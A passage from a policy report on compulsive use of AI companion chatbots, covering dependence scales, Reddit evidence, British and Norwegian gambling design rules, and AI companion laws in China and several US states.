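| Variation in answers explained | 74% | About 58% |
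| Clinical cut-off | None established | None |

The longer scale is more useful to a regulator because it separates people who use AI to feel better from people whose lives suffer because of it. On the shorter one, a student who trusts ChatGPT too much could get the same total as one who can't stop talking to it. Neither scale has a separate score for relapse, although failed attempts to cut down are among the clearest signs of compulsive use. Chen's team wrote eight relapse items, but they did not form a group of their own. The designers of another scale, the LLM-D12, left relapse out because they wanted to measure reliance, not addiction, according to *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026).

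Chen's team tested their scale mainly against other questionnaires. Scores correlated at 0.51 with social media addiction but at only 0.30 with the time students spent using AI, so neither hours of use nor the questionnaire is a good substitute for the other. In a further sample of 892 students, scores correlated at 0.74 with difficulties in friendships, partly because both questionnaires include items about losing touch with people offline. Scores correlated only weakly with general wellbeing (−0.05, or −0.14 after adjustment for age, use and other factors), so students whom the scale rates as dependent were about as satisfied with their lives as everyone else.

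### Cut-offs and false alarms

Without an agreed cut-off, estimates of how many people are dependent vary widely. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and a survey that found addictive use in 33% of 248 students in Zimbabwe. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. In Chen's validation sample, the average score was 3.83, above the midpoint of the scale, so a cut-off at the midpoint would probably have labelled most of the students dependent.

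Even an accurate questionnaire gives many false alarms when a problem is rare. Suppose 2% of a companion's users are compulsive, and a questionnaire correctly identifies 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 180 of the 200 compulsive users and 980 of the others. Only about one in six of the people flagged would have the problem, but a newspaper that counted them all could report that 12% of users were addicted. A regulator could still use the questionnaire to compare products or track changes if the false alarm rate stayed the same. It would need interviews to estimate how many people were compulsive.

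### Dependence on a chatbot after one conversation

Hwang and colleagues' longitudinal study gives another reason for caution. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, then asked some of them to chat weekly with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Of the 110 people who began the weekly chats, 84 were still taking part in the fourth week. After each chat, participants answered the same questions about the new chatbot that they had answered about their own companion.

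| Sign of dependence | How much higher their own companion scored after the first chat | After the fourth chat |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Tolerance | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Withdrawal | 0.65 | 0.64 |

These gaps are on a seven-point scale. The gap widened in the second week for 16 of the study's 22 measures, then narrowed for most measures. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can develop the kind of companionship they have with their own AI in as few as four conversations.

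After one conversation with a new chatbot, participants gave it almost the same tolerance score as their own companion, which many of them had used for over a month. Nobody can build up tolerance to a chatbot that quickly. The scores probably reflected how participants feel about chatbots in general, or how readily they agree with statements of this kind. Hwang and colleagues describe a strong carry-over from people's own companions to the new chatbot. If people score a familiar companion and a new chatbot alike on the salience and tolerance items, those items are of little use for finding out which product causes a problem.

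Withdrawal differed from the other two because participants consistently expected to miss their own companion more. This makes it the most promising for comparing products, although grief can produce the same answer, as the previous section showed.

### Usage data and the OpenAI and MIT studies

Usage logs avoid some of these problems because they record what people do. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and MIT published two linked studies of ChatGPT. One examined emotional use on the live service and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of that use. The other was the four-week randomised trial that Ophir and colleagues later discussed as an example of the difficulty of choosing a placebo.

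Averages can hide heavy users. If an app has 1,000 users, of whom 950 talk to it for 10 minutes a day and 50 for four hours, the average is 21.5 minutes, and the 50 heavy users account for 56% of the total time. If an update keeps each heavy user talking for an extra hour a day, the average rises by only three minutes and the median doesn't change. A regulator should therefore ask for figures on the heaviest 1% and 5% of users, and for the number of people who move into those groups after an update.

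*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes the trial, in which some participants had personal conversations with ChatGPT every day and a language model later coded what people had discussed. Vasiliu reports that talking by voice seemed to ease loneliness at first but that the benefit faded. Participants who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, rely on it more emotionally and have less contact with other people. Vasiliu concludes that how often people used the chatbot mattered more than what they discussed. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, which summarizes what seems to be the same trial, concludes instead that the results depend on how vulnerable people are and whether they use a chatbot emotionally or as a tool.

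The trial provides stronger evidence about the effects of topic than of heavy use. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so differences between topics are evidence of cause. But as Ophir and colleagues noted, lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer, so heavy users could end the month lonelier even if chatting had no effect. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but it is harder to adjust for events during the trial, such as a partner leaving in the second week, that make someone lonelier and lead them to talk more.

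In the study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. Using AI to escape bad feelings or find company explained this link, but using it for fun or schoolwork did not. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, giving up AI for two weeks made people slightly less lonely. This is stronger evidence of an effect because the researchers assigned the break at random. Both findings can be true, since unhappy people may seek out a chatbot that then leaves them a little lonelier.

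Companies routinely test new features on a random subset of users, so they could answer the question more directly by repeating the evening-message comparison proposed for Wren and measuring late-night use among the heaviest users. They could also count behaviour that suggests people are struggling to cut back, such as deleting and reinstalling the app or overriding a time limit they set themselves. These counts don't require anyone to read private conversations, but they don't prove compulsive use, because people also delete apps to free up storage.

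Outside researchers can rarely do this work. Hwang's team offered survey participants $15 to share their chat history, to confirm that they used a companion, and 167 of 303 did. Replika and Character.AI were then the only popular companion apps that let users export their data, and people willing to share intimate conversations for that sum may not be typical. A regulator legally able to demand anonymous counts from every provider would learn much more.

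### What users write about themselves

Online posts describe things that usage logs can't record, such as why people return to a chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots, and 197 of them mentioned at least one symptom. The title refers to the idea that users can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort.

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
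|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55% |
| Conflict | 63 | 32% |
| Trouble managing emotions | 47 | 24% |
| Relapse | 45 | 23% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% |

The researchers sorted the entries into three types. The most common was escapist roleplay (125 entries), in which people become absorbed in stories they create with a chatbot. In 86 entries, people had become attached to the chatbot as a friend or partner, which the paper calls a pseudosocial companion. In the other 13, people couldn't stop asking questions, which the paper calls epistemic rabbit holes. A regulator who looked only for declarations of love would miss the largest group, because people can be hooked on a story without being attached to a character.

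The types may also need different remedies. In 18 of 19 entries about escapist roleplay, people found a hobby or similar activity, such as writing, helpful. All four people with a companion problem who tried making real connections said it helped, while all three with a roleplay problem who tried it said it didn't. Simply trying to stop was helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. These numbers are too small to guide treatment, but they suggest that a clinic should ask what a person uses the chatbot for.

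The researchers did not find tolerance in the usual sense. Some people spent more time with chatbots, but it was more common for people to open additional conversations or use chatbots for more purposes. The researchers suggest redefining tolerance to include these changes. That may be right, but people also find more uses for a phone or a kitchen knife, so the broader definition would need evidence that the earlier uses had stopped satisfying them.

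For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between people and companions. The model assigned each companion one of ten roles, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, and flagged signs of addiction based on Griffiths' six components. Romantic partners and soulmates were the most likely to dominate people's thoughts and routines (29% and 32% of interactions). Among the roles the researchers highlight, coaches were most often linked to disruption of daily life (25%).

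The result for coaches suggests that a companion doesn't have to be romantic to cause trouble, but it is less certain than the size of the dataset implies. About 90% of the posts came from the Replika and Character.AI communities, and only about 144 interactions involved soulmates. In a check on 40 examples, the model agreed with human annotators about signs of addiction 80% of the time, so it would make many errors across thousands of interactions.

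The definitions are a bigger problem. Agarwal and colleagues replaced tolerance with "attachment to chatbot", which makes attachment a sign of addiction by definition. In one of their examples, a person sends a companion a photograph of a burrito and is then blushing and distracted at work. The researchers count this as two signs, mood modification and salience, but many people would call it a crush. The researchers also prompted the model to complete a sentence about how the AI had harmed the author, and it listed 10,852 harms, or 1.3 per interaction. It could answer "none", but the prompt probably made it more likely to report a harm.

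### Who posts and who doesn't

Like the Replika posts, these samples can't show how common a problem is. The AI Genie team searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", then kept only posts by people who said they had the problem, so it is unsurprising that the posts describe symptoms. The shares in the table reflect only what people chose to mention. Someone who wrote about neglecting schoolwork may also have tried and failed to quit without saying so.

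The bias can also be in the opposite direction. People who are content with a companion may have no reason to write about it, while the worst affected may be too ashamed to post. Agarwal's team kept only relatively popular posts from the Character.AI community, and popular posts tend to be funny or dramatic. Both studies used mainly English-language forums and could count a frequent poster more than once.

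Posts are better for discovering problems than for counting them. Two people in the AI Genie study who were trying to give up a chatbot dreamed about using it, as some people recovering from drug addiction dream about drugs. Others with a history of maladaptive daydreaming (fantasy so absorbing that it disrupts daily life) said chatbots had made it worse. A researcher designing a questionnaire would probably not have thought to ask about either. Once researchers have found a possible risk in posts, they can survey randomly chosen users to measure how common it is.

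### Whether it is an addiction

Psychiatry's two main manuals don't recognise any disorder of chatbot use. The American DSM-5-TR includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition needing more study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling and gaming disorders. *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, compares free chatbots to a drug dealer's free samples but still considers it far too early to add a diagnosis.

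Researchers who apply addiction criteria point to people who neglect work, lose sleep and repeatedly fail to stop. One person in the AI Genie study reinstalled the app every time they deleted it and said doing anything else made their chest hurt. The paper argues that such accounts provide the evidence of harm that critics demand, and that leaving real problems undiagnosed is also damaging.

The best-known critics are Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux, who argued in 2025 that people are not becoming "AIholic". As Vasiliu summarises their case, they see no convincing evidence that chatbot use causes impaired control, distress or loss of functioning, and they doubt the scales meant to measure addiction. They also see a familiar moral panic about new technology. Posts on Reddit don't fully rebut this case, because nobody has examined the people who wrote them or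 established whether the chatbot caused their difficulties. But the posts make it harder to deny that some people struggle to stop.

A case that Vasiliu describes shows why the label is difficult to apply. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired, and talked to them for about two hours a day. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and dropped romantic themes. He improved over the next ten days without giving up the chatbot, whereas people with alcoholism are usually advised to stop drinking. His use may have been a way of coping with depression, as Vasiliu suggests some problematic use is, and one case can't show whether he would have improved without the change.

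The choice of criteria can decide who counts as ill. The DSM's proposed gaming disorder has nine criteria, and a diagnosis requires five within a year. Suppose a user thinks about her AI companion most of the day (preoccupation), talks to it more than she used to (tolerance), feels miserable when it is unavailable (withdrawal), uses it to escape bad moods (escapism) and hides it from her sister to avoid being laughed at (deception). She meets five criteria, yet she sleeps well, sees her friends and has never wanted to cut down. A psychiatrist would also look for serious distress or impairment, but a questionnaire that only counts symptoms would classify her as disordered.

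The ICD's three main features of gaming disorder are impaired control, giving gaming priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite harm. Greta has none of them. Vasiliu's provisional framework for chatbots similarly includes loss of control, impaired functioning and persistence despite known harm, but it adds emotional reliance. That addition is questionable for companions, since many people use them for emotional support.

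Even before psychiatrists agree on how to diagnose compulsive use, a regulator could survey a random sample of each companion's users every few months. The survey would ask whether they had tried to cut down and failed, and whether their use had seriously harmed their sleep, work or relationships. Users of a plain assistant could answer the same questions for comparison. If 6% of a companion's users reported both a failed attempt and serious harm, compared with 1% of the assistant's users, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. Interviews could then establish how many of those people had been struggling before they started using the app.

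## Design limits from gambling machines to AI companions

If surveys show that an AI companion's users are struggling to stop, a regulator has to decide what its maker must change. Gambling regulators have long made such decisions. They slow games down, ban particular features and sometimes cap losses, and Britain's regulator has published an assessment of its rules. Governments have begun to write similar rules for AI companions, although nobody has yet shown which features lead to compulsive use.

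### How a slot machine's features work

The speed of a slot machine helps to determine how fast a player loses money. The average loss per hour is

stake × spins per hour × share of each stake that the machine keeps

At one spin every 2.5 seconds, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour. If each spin costs £1 and the machine keeps 5% on average, the player loses about £72 an hour. Slowing the machine to one spin every five seconds would halve the loss to £36. Fast play also leaves less time to reconsider between bets. Greo Evidence Insights' *Product risk*, a summary for gambling regulators, links fast, high-frequency games to harm and to chasing losses, which means betting more to win back money already lost.

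There is less experimental evidence that speed weakens self-control. In *The Impact of Video Lottery Game Speed on Gamblers*, Ladouceur and Sévigny (2006) randomly assigned 43 people to machines that ran a game every 5 or every 15 seconds. People on the fast machines played more games and made larger underestimates of how many they had played. But speed made no detectable difference to their concentration, motivation to play or control over time and money. A study of 43 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and the participants were occasional players, so the result may not apply to people with a gambling problem.

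Other features affect what players notice or believe. Autoplay places one bet after another without a button press, so the player never has to decide to continue. A spin-stop button lets the player halt the reels early, which speeds up the game. Pressing it can also create an illusion of control, although the software has already determined the result.

A loss disguised as a win is a payout smaller than the stake that a gambling machine presents as a win. Suppose a player bets 5p on each of 20 lines, £1 in total, and one line pays 30p. The machine flashes and plays a tune, although the player has lost 70p.

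### Britain's rules for online slots

The Gambling Commission (2021), which regulates gambling in Great Britain, announced a package of rules for online slots in February 2021 and gave operators until 31 October to comply. It chose slots because they had the highest average losses per player of any online gambling product. Its figures showed average spending of £67 a month on slots, compared with £45 on betting on real events and £36 on casino products. The rules:

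- set a minimum of 2.5 seconds between the start of one spin and the start of the next
- ban autoplay
- ban features that speed up play or give an illusion of control
- ban sounds and images that celebrate a return equal to or below the stake
- require operators to display the player's net winnings or losses and the time spent in the session.

The Commission also permanently banned reverse withdrawals for all online gambling. These had let customers cancel a withdrawal they had requested and gamble the money.

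In *Online games design and reverse withdrawals*, the Gambling Commission explained that it had copied the 2.5-second minimum from a class of slot machine in betting shops and arcades because it wanted a common baseline for evaluating the rules. The figure has little to do with any measured threshold for harm, and the Commission said that nobody should treat it as "safe" or "unsafe". In its consultation, 65% of respondents supported a minimum. One academic respondent argued that 2.5 seconds was too short for the arousal from the previous bet to subside, and others suggested three or five seconds. Several operators preferred slower spins at higher stakes.

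Opponents of the rule predicted that players would compensate with longer sessions or larger stakes, or move to unlicensed sites. The rule also requires players to release the start button and press it again for each game, because holding it down would otherwise amount to autoplay.

### What changed after October 2021

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes*, published in June 2023, found little sign of the side effects that opponents had predicted and little evidence that players had gained more control. The law firm Wiggin reported the figures for long sessions, and the spin counts come from the Commission's *Displacement to other games*.

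| Outcome | After the changes |
|---|---|
| Sessions longer than 60 minutes | Fell from 7.8% to 6.9% of sessions |
| Stakes | No increase |
| Playing several slots at once | Significantly less common |
| Move to other products or illegal sites | No sizeable shift to other products, no evidence of a shift to illegal sites |
| Total spins over six months, in a sample of operators | Rose from 35.6 billion to 36.5 billion |
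| Players' reports of binges | Stable |
| Keeping to the intended playing time | No significant change |
| Awareness of time and money spent | High before and after |
| Rate of problem gambling | Impossible to compare |

Long sessions became about 12% less common, while the total number of spins rose by 2.5%. The total could rise because slots were becoming more popular, and it doesn't measure how much each person played.

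Reports of binge gambling stayed stable, which is the most relevant result for compulsive use. The Gambling Commission's survey described a binge as spending more than intended or ignoring one's usual spending limits, and a regulator would want to reduce similar behavior among companion users. The assessment found some positive signs in players' financial losses, so the rules may have reduced how much players lost during binges but not how often they binged. Surveys may also not be sensitive enough to detect a modest improvement. In addition, games that already took longer than 2.5 seconds a spin didn't have to slow down.

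The study can't show that any particular rule caused these changes. The Gambling Commission acknowledged that it had introduced several measures at once, that the pandemic was still affecting gambling, and that companies had made their own changes at different times. The study also had no comparison group of British players still using the old games. The problem gambling rate was impossible to assess because the health survey that measured it changed its method between 2018 and 2021.

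A regulator of AI companions could avoid most of these difficulties by staggering its rules. Suppose a law banned clingy goodbyes in January and evening messages in July, and each provider applied each change three months early for half its users. The regulator could then estimate the effect of each rule separately. The British regulator expected effects to become harder to attribute over time, so each rule has to include the comparison from the start.

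### Later limits in Britain and Norway

Britain has since limited stakes as well as speed. The culture department (DCMS) consulted in 2023 on a maximum stake of between £2 and £15 a spin, according to its *Government response to consultation on proposals*. The government settled on £5 for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24, and both limits took effect in spring 2025. Together, the stake limits and the minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin cap the average loss at £360 an hour for the older group and £144 for the younger one, if the machine keeps 5% of stakes.

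CMS Law-Now's *Gambling white paper consultations* (2024) describes how the Gambling Commission also consulted on design rules for online games other than slots. Since January 2025, rounds of other online casino games have had to last at least five seconds, and the restrictions on autoplay and false wins apply to these games too.

Norway caps gambling losses directly. It removed its slot machines in 2007, and Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, later introduced replacements that require a personal card and enforce loss limits. Since 2016, the company's customers have also had to set a monthly loss limit of no more than 20,000 kroner across its games.

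*The Effect of Loss-Limit Reminders on Gambling Behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) used data from about 54,000 of these customers. Those who got a message on reaching 80% of their limit later wagered less than similar customers who got no message. The researchers matched customers rather than assigning messages at random, so some of the difference could come from people having an unusually expensive month and then returning to normal. The data also exclude gambling on foreign websites. Still, a Norwegian player who ignores every message eventually reaches a limit on losses with that company, whereas a British player can ignore the time display and keep gambling until their money runs out.

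### Which gambling rules suit a companion

Some of these rules transfer to AI companions almost unchanged, but others depend on features unique to gambling, such as a known loss on each bet.

| Gambling rule | Nearest rule for a companion | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per spin | A delay before each reply | Badly |
| No autoplay | No messages unless the user writes first | Fairly well |
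| No losses disguised as wins | No celebration of streaks or long sessions | Partly |
| No illusion of control | No claims to be human or have feelings | Partly |
| No reverse withdrawals | No pressure after a goodbye | Well |
| Display of time spent | The same display | Well |
| Display of net losses, or a cap on them | Display or cap of spending on extras | Only where extras are for sale |

The speed rule is the weakest candidate. A slot player can bet again as soon as the reels stop, so the machine sets the pace. In a text conversation, the user also has to read the reply and write an answer, which usually takes much longer than 2.5 seconds, so a short delay would hardly slow anyone down. A ten-minute delay would, but it would make the chat more like correspondence and might leave a frightened person waiting. Under a flat subscription, slower replies also don't reduce the user's losses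 as slower spins do, because each reply costs nothing extra.

The autoplay rule has a closer counterpart in a limit on unprompted messages, which start a conversation without a decision from the user, much as autoplay starts the next bet without a fresh decision from the player. A regulator can check compliance by looking at who wrote first. But some people want a companion to remind them to take their medicine, so a sensible rule would let users request specific reminders and ban all other unprompted messages.

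The closest parallel is between reverse withdrawals in gambling and companions that beg users to stay when they say goodbye. A person who asks to withdraw money from a gambling account has decided to stop, and a reverse withdrawal lets them undo that decision soon after making it. A companion's pleas also give a departing user a chance to change their mind. Farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues provide direct evidence that such pleas work on people. Banning them would take little away from users, because a companion could still be affectionate and say goodnight.

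A ban on losses disguised as wins works because anyone can check whether the payout was smaller than the stake. No such calculation shows whether an evening with Wren, the imaginary companion, was a loss. When an app congratulates a user on a 100-day streak, the streak may reflect a problem or a friendship that helped the user through a bad winter. A regulator could still ban the congratulations, but it would need evidence that streaks lead to unwanted use.

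The illusion of control is a false belief about how a machine works, and so is the belief that a companion is a person. Someone who learns that the spin-stop button has no effect on the result may lose interest in pressing it. But most companion users probably already know that they are talking to software, so reminding them would not correct a false belief. Banning companions from claiming to be human would protect the minority who are confused, but not people who know what the companion is and still can't stop using it.

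Gambling machines and AI companions differ most in how users pay. If Wren costs £10 a month, the sixth hour of an evening costs no more than the first, so a display of spending would show £10 all month and a loss cap would have no effect. For companions that sell gifts, extra messages or romantic features, British-style displays and Norwegian-style limits could apply to those purchases almost as written.

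A cap on hours is not equivalent, because almost everyone who loses £72 would prefer to have kept it, while many people are glad of an hour's conversation. A better counterpart to net loss might be the difference between planned and actual use, as in the Sunday and Tuesday comparison proposed for Wren. A display could show that the user planned 30 minutes tonight and has now spent 110. Users would have to state a plan, and some would stop doing so, but the difference would show them something about their control that time alone does not.

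### Companion rules already in law

By December 2026, China, New York and California required AI companions to interrupt long use or remind people that they are talking to a machine. Washington and Oregon have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | In force | Who gets the notice | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | All users | At the start, though not more than once a day, then at least every three hours | The user is not talking to a human |
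| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Users the operator knows are under 18 | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| China, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | All users | After more than two hours of continuous use | The time spent |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | All users | At the start, then at least every three hours | The chatbot is not human |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Known minors, and users of companions directed to minors | At the start, then at least every hour | The chatbot is not human |
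| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the output is artificial |

An adult in China who opened Wren at 10 p.m. and talked without a pause until 12.50 a.m. would get a reminder of the time just after midnight. In New York or Washington, the same user would see at most one notice, at 10 p.m., because the next would be due at 1 a.m. In the same session, a 15-year-old in California would get no break reminder, while one in Washington would get notices at 10, 11 and midnight, none of which has to mention a break.

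*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) points out that California's reminder requirement applies to "continuing" interactions without making clear how long a pause must be to reset the clock. Someone who talks to a companion for four separate 50-minute periods in a day has spent over three hours with it but might never see a reminder. Basing reminders on total daily use would reach this person.

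#### China

China's measures cover the widest range of behaviour. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026, Japanese translation) applies to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Xinhua reports in *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) that the rules exclude task-oriented services, such as customer service and education, and prohibit systems from encouraging addictive use.

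When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a noticeable alert, such as a pop-up, stating that the content comes from AI. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026), the provider must also end the service immediately when a user asks to leave, rather than keep them talking. This exit requirement is almost exactly the farewell rule that the gambling comparison suggests, and it protects adults as well as children.

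The dependence rule is harder to apply. Without an agreed cut-off for excessive dependence, providers might alert almost everyone or almost nobody, depending on how cautious they are. Telling a dependent user that the companion is a machine may also not address the cause of the problem.

Some companies reacted by removing features. Yang reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major Chinese AI platforms, suspended customised agents, including virtual romantic partners and recreations of dead people. If companies find it easier to close a feature than to redesign it, an anti-dependence rule could cause the kind of sudden loss that distressed Replika's users. Regulators would learn a lot by surveying the people who lost access to the suspended agents.

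#### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot capable of meeting a person's social needs and sustaining a relationship across conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. That definition could include a general assistant. Operators must tell all users that the companion isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled, but they only have to remind users to take breaks if they know the users are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

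An earlier draft of California's law was closer to gambling regulation. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee described the draft as including a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", as on a slot machine. The final law has no such rule. Oregon has since adopted a version for minors, barring variable rewards or affirmations that reinforce behaviour or maximise engagement. This rule is easy to apply to a virtual gift that arrives at random, but much harder to apply to conversation, because the warmth of a language model's replies always varies somewhat.

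California extended its rules in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law imposes time limits for minors. An analysis for the California Legislature, written before the final amendments, described limits on time and push notifications as default settings that only a parent could change. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. This closes the gap left by SB 243, under which an operator that didn't know a child's age had no duty to remind the child to take a break.

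New York's first AI companion law uses a narrower definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a system is an AI companion only if it remembers earlier interactions to personalise the conversation, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A designer could arguably avoid the law by making a companion wait for the user to raise any emotional subject.

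The notice is also limited in content. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. It does not require any mention of the time or a break, though Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* presents the notice as a way to "interrupt extended use".

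A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and regulates how AI companions behave towards minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature, including flattery, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and any output implying a personal relationship. The bill also bars a companion from using personal matters that a minor mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

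Many of these features appear on the list for scoring Wren, but the law bans them without any measurement of what each one does. The memory rule is the most doubtful. It would weaken the sense of a shared history, but it would also stop a companion from remembering a teenager's bedtime. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Gluck's concern that several broad or undefined categories leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A ban on flattery, for example, could make an operator nervous about letting its companion tell a 14-year-old that an essay is good.

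#### Washington

Washington's law names specific techniques, which makes it easier to test. For minors, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques that cause a companion to start or prolong an emotional relationship. It lists eight:

- prompting the user to return for support or companionship
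- excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partnership
- showing distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the companion
- encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
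- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

An inspector could test the fourth item by repeating the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues. But the item doesn't cover a "one more thing" reply that works through curiosity without simulating distress. A regulator might be able to argue that the item on discouraging breaks covers it. Oregon's similar rule, which covers distress and attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, has the same gap.

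Neither state's list protects adults. That may be a reasonable political choice, since adults have more right to take risks, but the best evidence for such a ban comes from the farewell experiments, which tested adults. British slot players must also be adults, and Britain still bans autoplay in their games.

### Whether reminders change behaviour

Reminders are popular with legislators because they are inexpensive and leave the user free to continue. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for software. None of the AI companion studies described here has tested this claim.

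Evidence from gambling suggests that the effect of pop-up messages will be small. *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined what slot players did when a message appeared after 1,000 consecutive games, which takes about 42 minutes at 2.5 seconds a spin. When the message was simple, 0.67% stopped immediately. This rose to 1.39% with a longer message that also told players that few people play so many games and corrected common mistaken beliefs about winning. The longer message doubled the rate, but only about one more person stopped for every 140 who saw it.

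Some players may have stopped later because of the message, so counting only immediate stops may understate its effect. The comparison still suggests that wording matters. New York's notice gives most users a fact they already know, while China's gives the time they have spent talking, which they may not know. Neither requires a comparison with how long the user intended to talk or how long other people talk.

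A reminder also has to appear early enough. In Britain, about 93% of online slot sessions after the changes lasted an hour or less. If companion sessions are similar, very few users will see a three-hour notice. Those who do may include the people most in need of help, but they will already have ignored other reasons to stop for three hours. Providers know how long their sessions last, and a legislature could ask for those figures before choosing an interval.

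Stronger limits don't always work either. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues analysed over 7 billion hours of play and found no credible fall in heavy gaming (*No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry*, 2023). The data did not include players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. Children could also have borrowed an adult's account, and the same could happen with AI companions.

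By contrast, the limits people set for themselves in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues did reduce use. This suggests a different default for adults. At the start of each week, the companion would ask how much time they want to spend and enforce that limit, with any increase taking effect the next day. Anyone could decline to set a limit, though some people who need one would also decline.

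### Interrupting someone in distress

A slot machine can pause at any moment without hurting the player, but an AI companion can't always do so. Suppose a user named Hana has talked about her brother's death for almost three hours and has just begun to describe thoughts of killing herself. If she then gets a reminder that no human is listening and that she should take a break, she might reasonably read it as a rejection.

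The notice rules in SB 243, New York's section 1702 and Washington's law make no exception for such a conversation. California and Washington also require companions to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so Hana could get the helpline number and the reminder within a minute of each other. The combination might be harmless, or the reminder might make her close the app before she reads the number.

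Someone who has spent three hours describing suicidal thoughts to a chatbot also needs to talk to a person, and a well-written interruption could help her do that. The law could let a provider postpone the routine notice during a crisis but require it to offer a human contact instead. The exception would have to be narrow, because a provider could otherwise avoid all interruptions by classifying every sad conversation as a crisis.

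Rules on goodbyes have a similar problem, because a goodbye can also be a warning sign of suicide. China's measures require the service to stop when a user asks to leave, and Washington's ban on simulated distress applies when a minor wants to end a conversation. Such rules should let a companion ask once whether the user is safe and give a helpline number, but ban it from pretending to grab the user's arm.

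Researchers could test the wording by randomly assigning adults in ordinary but emotional conversations to see a statement that the companion is a machine, the time with an offer to save the conversation for tomorrow, or a suggestion to contact a named friend. They would then record how people felt, how soon they stopped chatting and whether they contacted anyone. People at risk of suicide would need separate studies with clinicians present. Until those studies are done, legislators are choosing the wording for the most vulnerable users without evidence.

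## Turning test results into legal thresholds

No AI companion law passed so far sets a test result that a product must meet. Under American drug law, officials use evidence of a drug's abuse potential, including test results, to place it in one of five schedules, each with its own restrictions, but they have no formula for doing so.

### How a drug gets its schedule

The five schedules come from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. As the FDA explains, Schedule I is for drugs with a high abuse potential, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. A drug with abuse potential and an accepted medical use goes into Schedule II, III, IV or V, depending on its relative abuse potential and how much dependence it causes. The restrictions generally get milder from Schedule I to Schedule V. For example, a pharmacist can't refill a Schedule II prescription but can refill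 a Schedule III or IV prescription up to five times in six months.

The company first proposes a schedule, or argues that the drug needs none, and submits its full protocols and primary data. The FDA's Controlled Substance Staff reviews these and drafts a recommendation. The National Institute on Drug Abuse, the government's addiction research institute, gives its opinion, and the health department sends the recommendation to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA then does its own analysis and issues the rule. Under the Act, the health department's scientific and medical findings bind the DEA, which can't control a drug if the department recommends against it.

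The Act lists eight factors for officials to consider. Most have a plausible counterpart for an AI companion.

| Factor for a drug | Counterpart for a companion |
|---|---|
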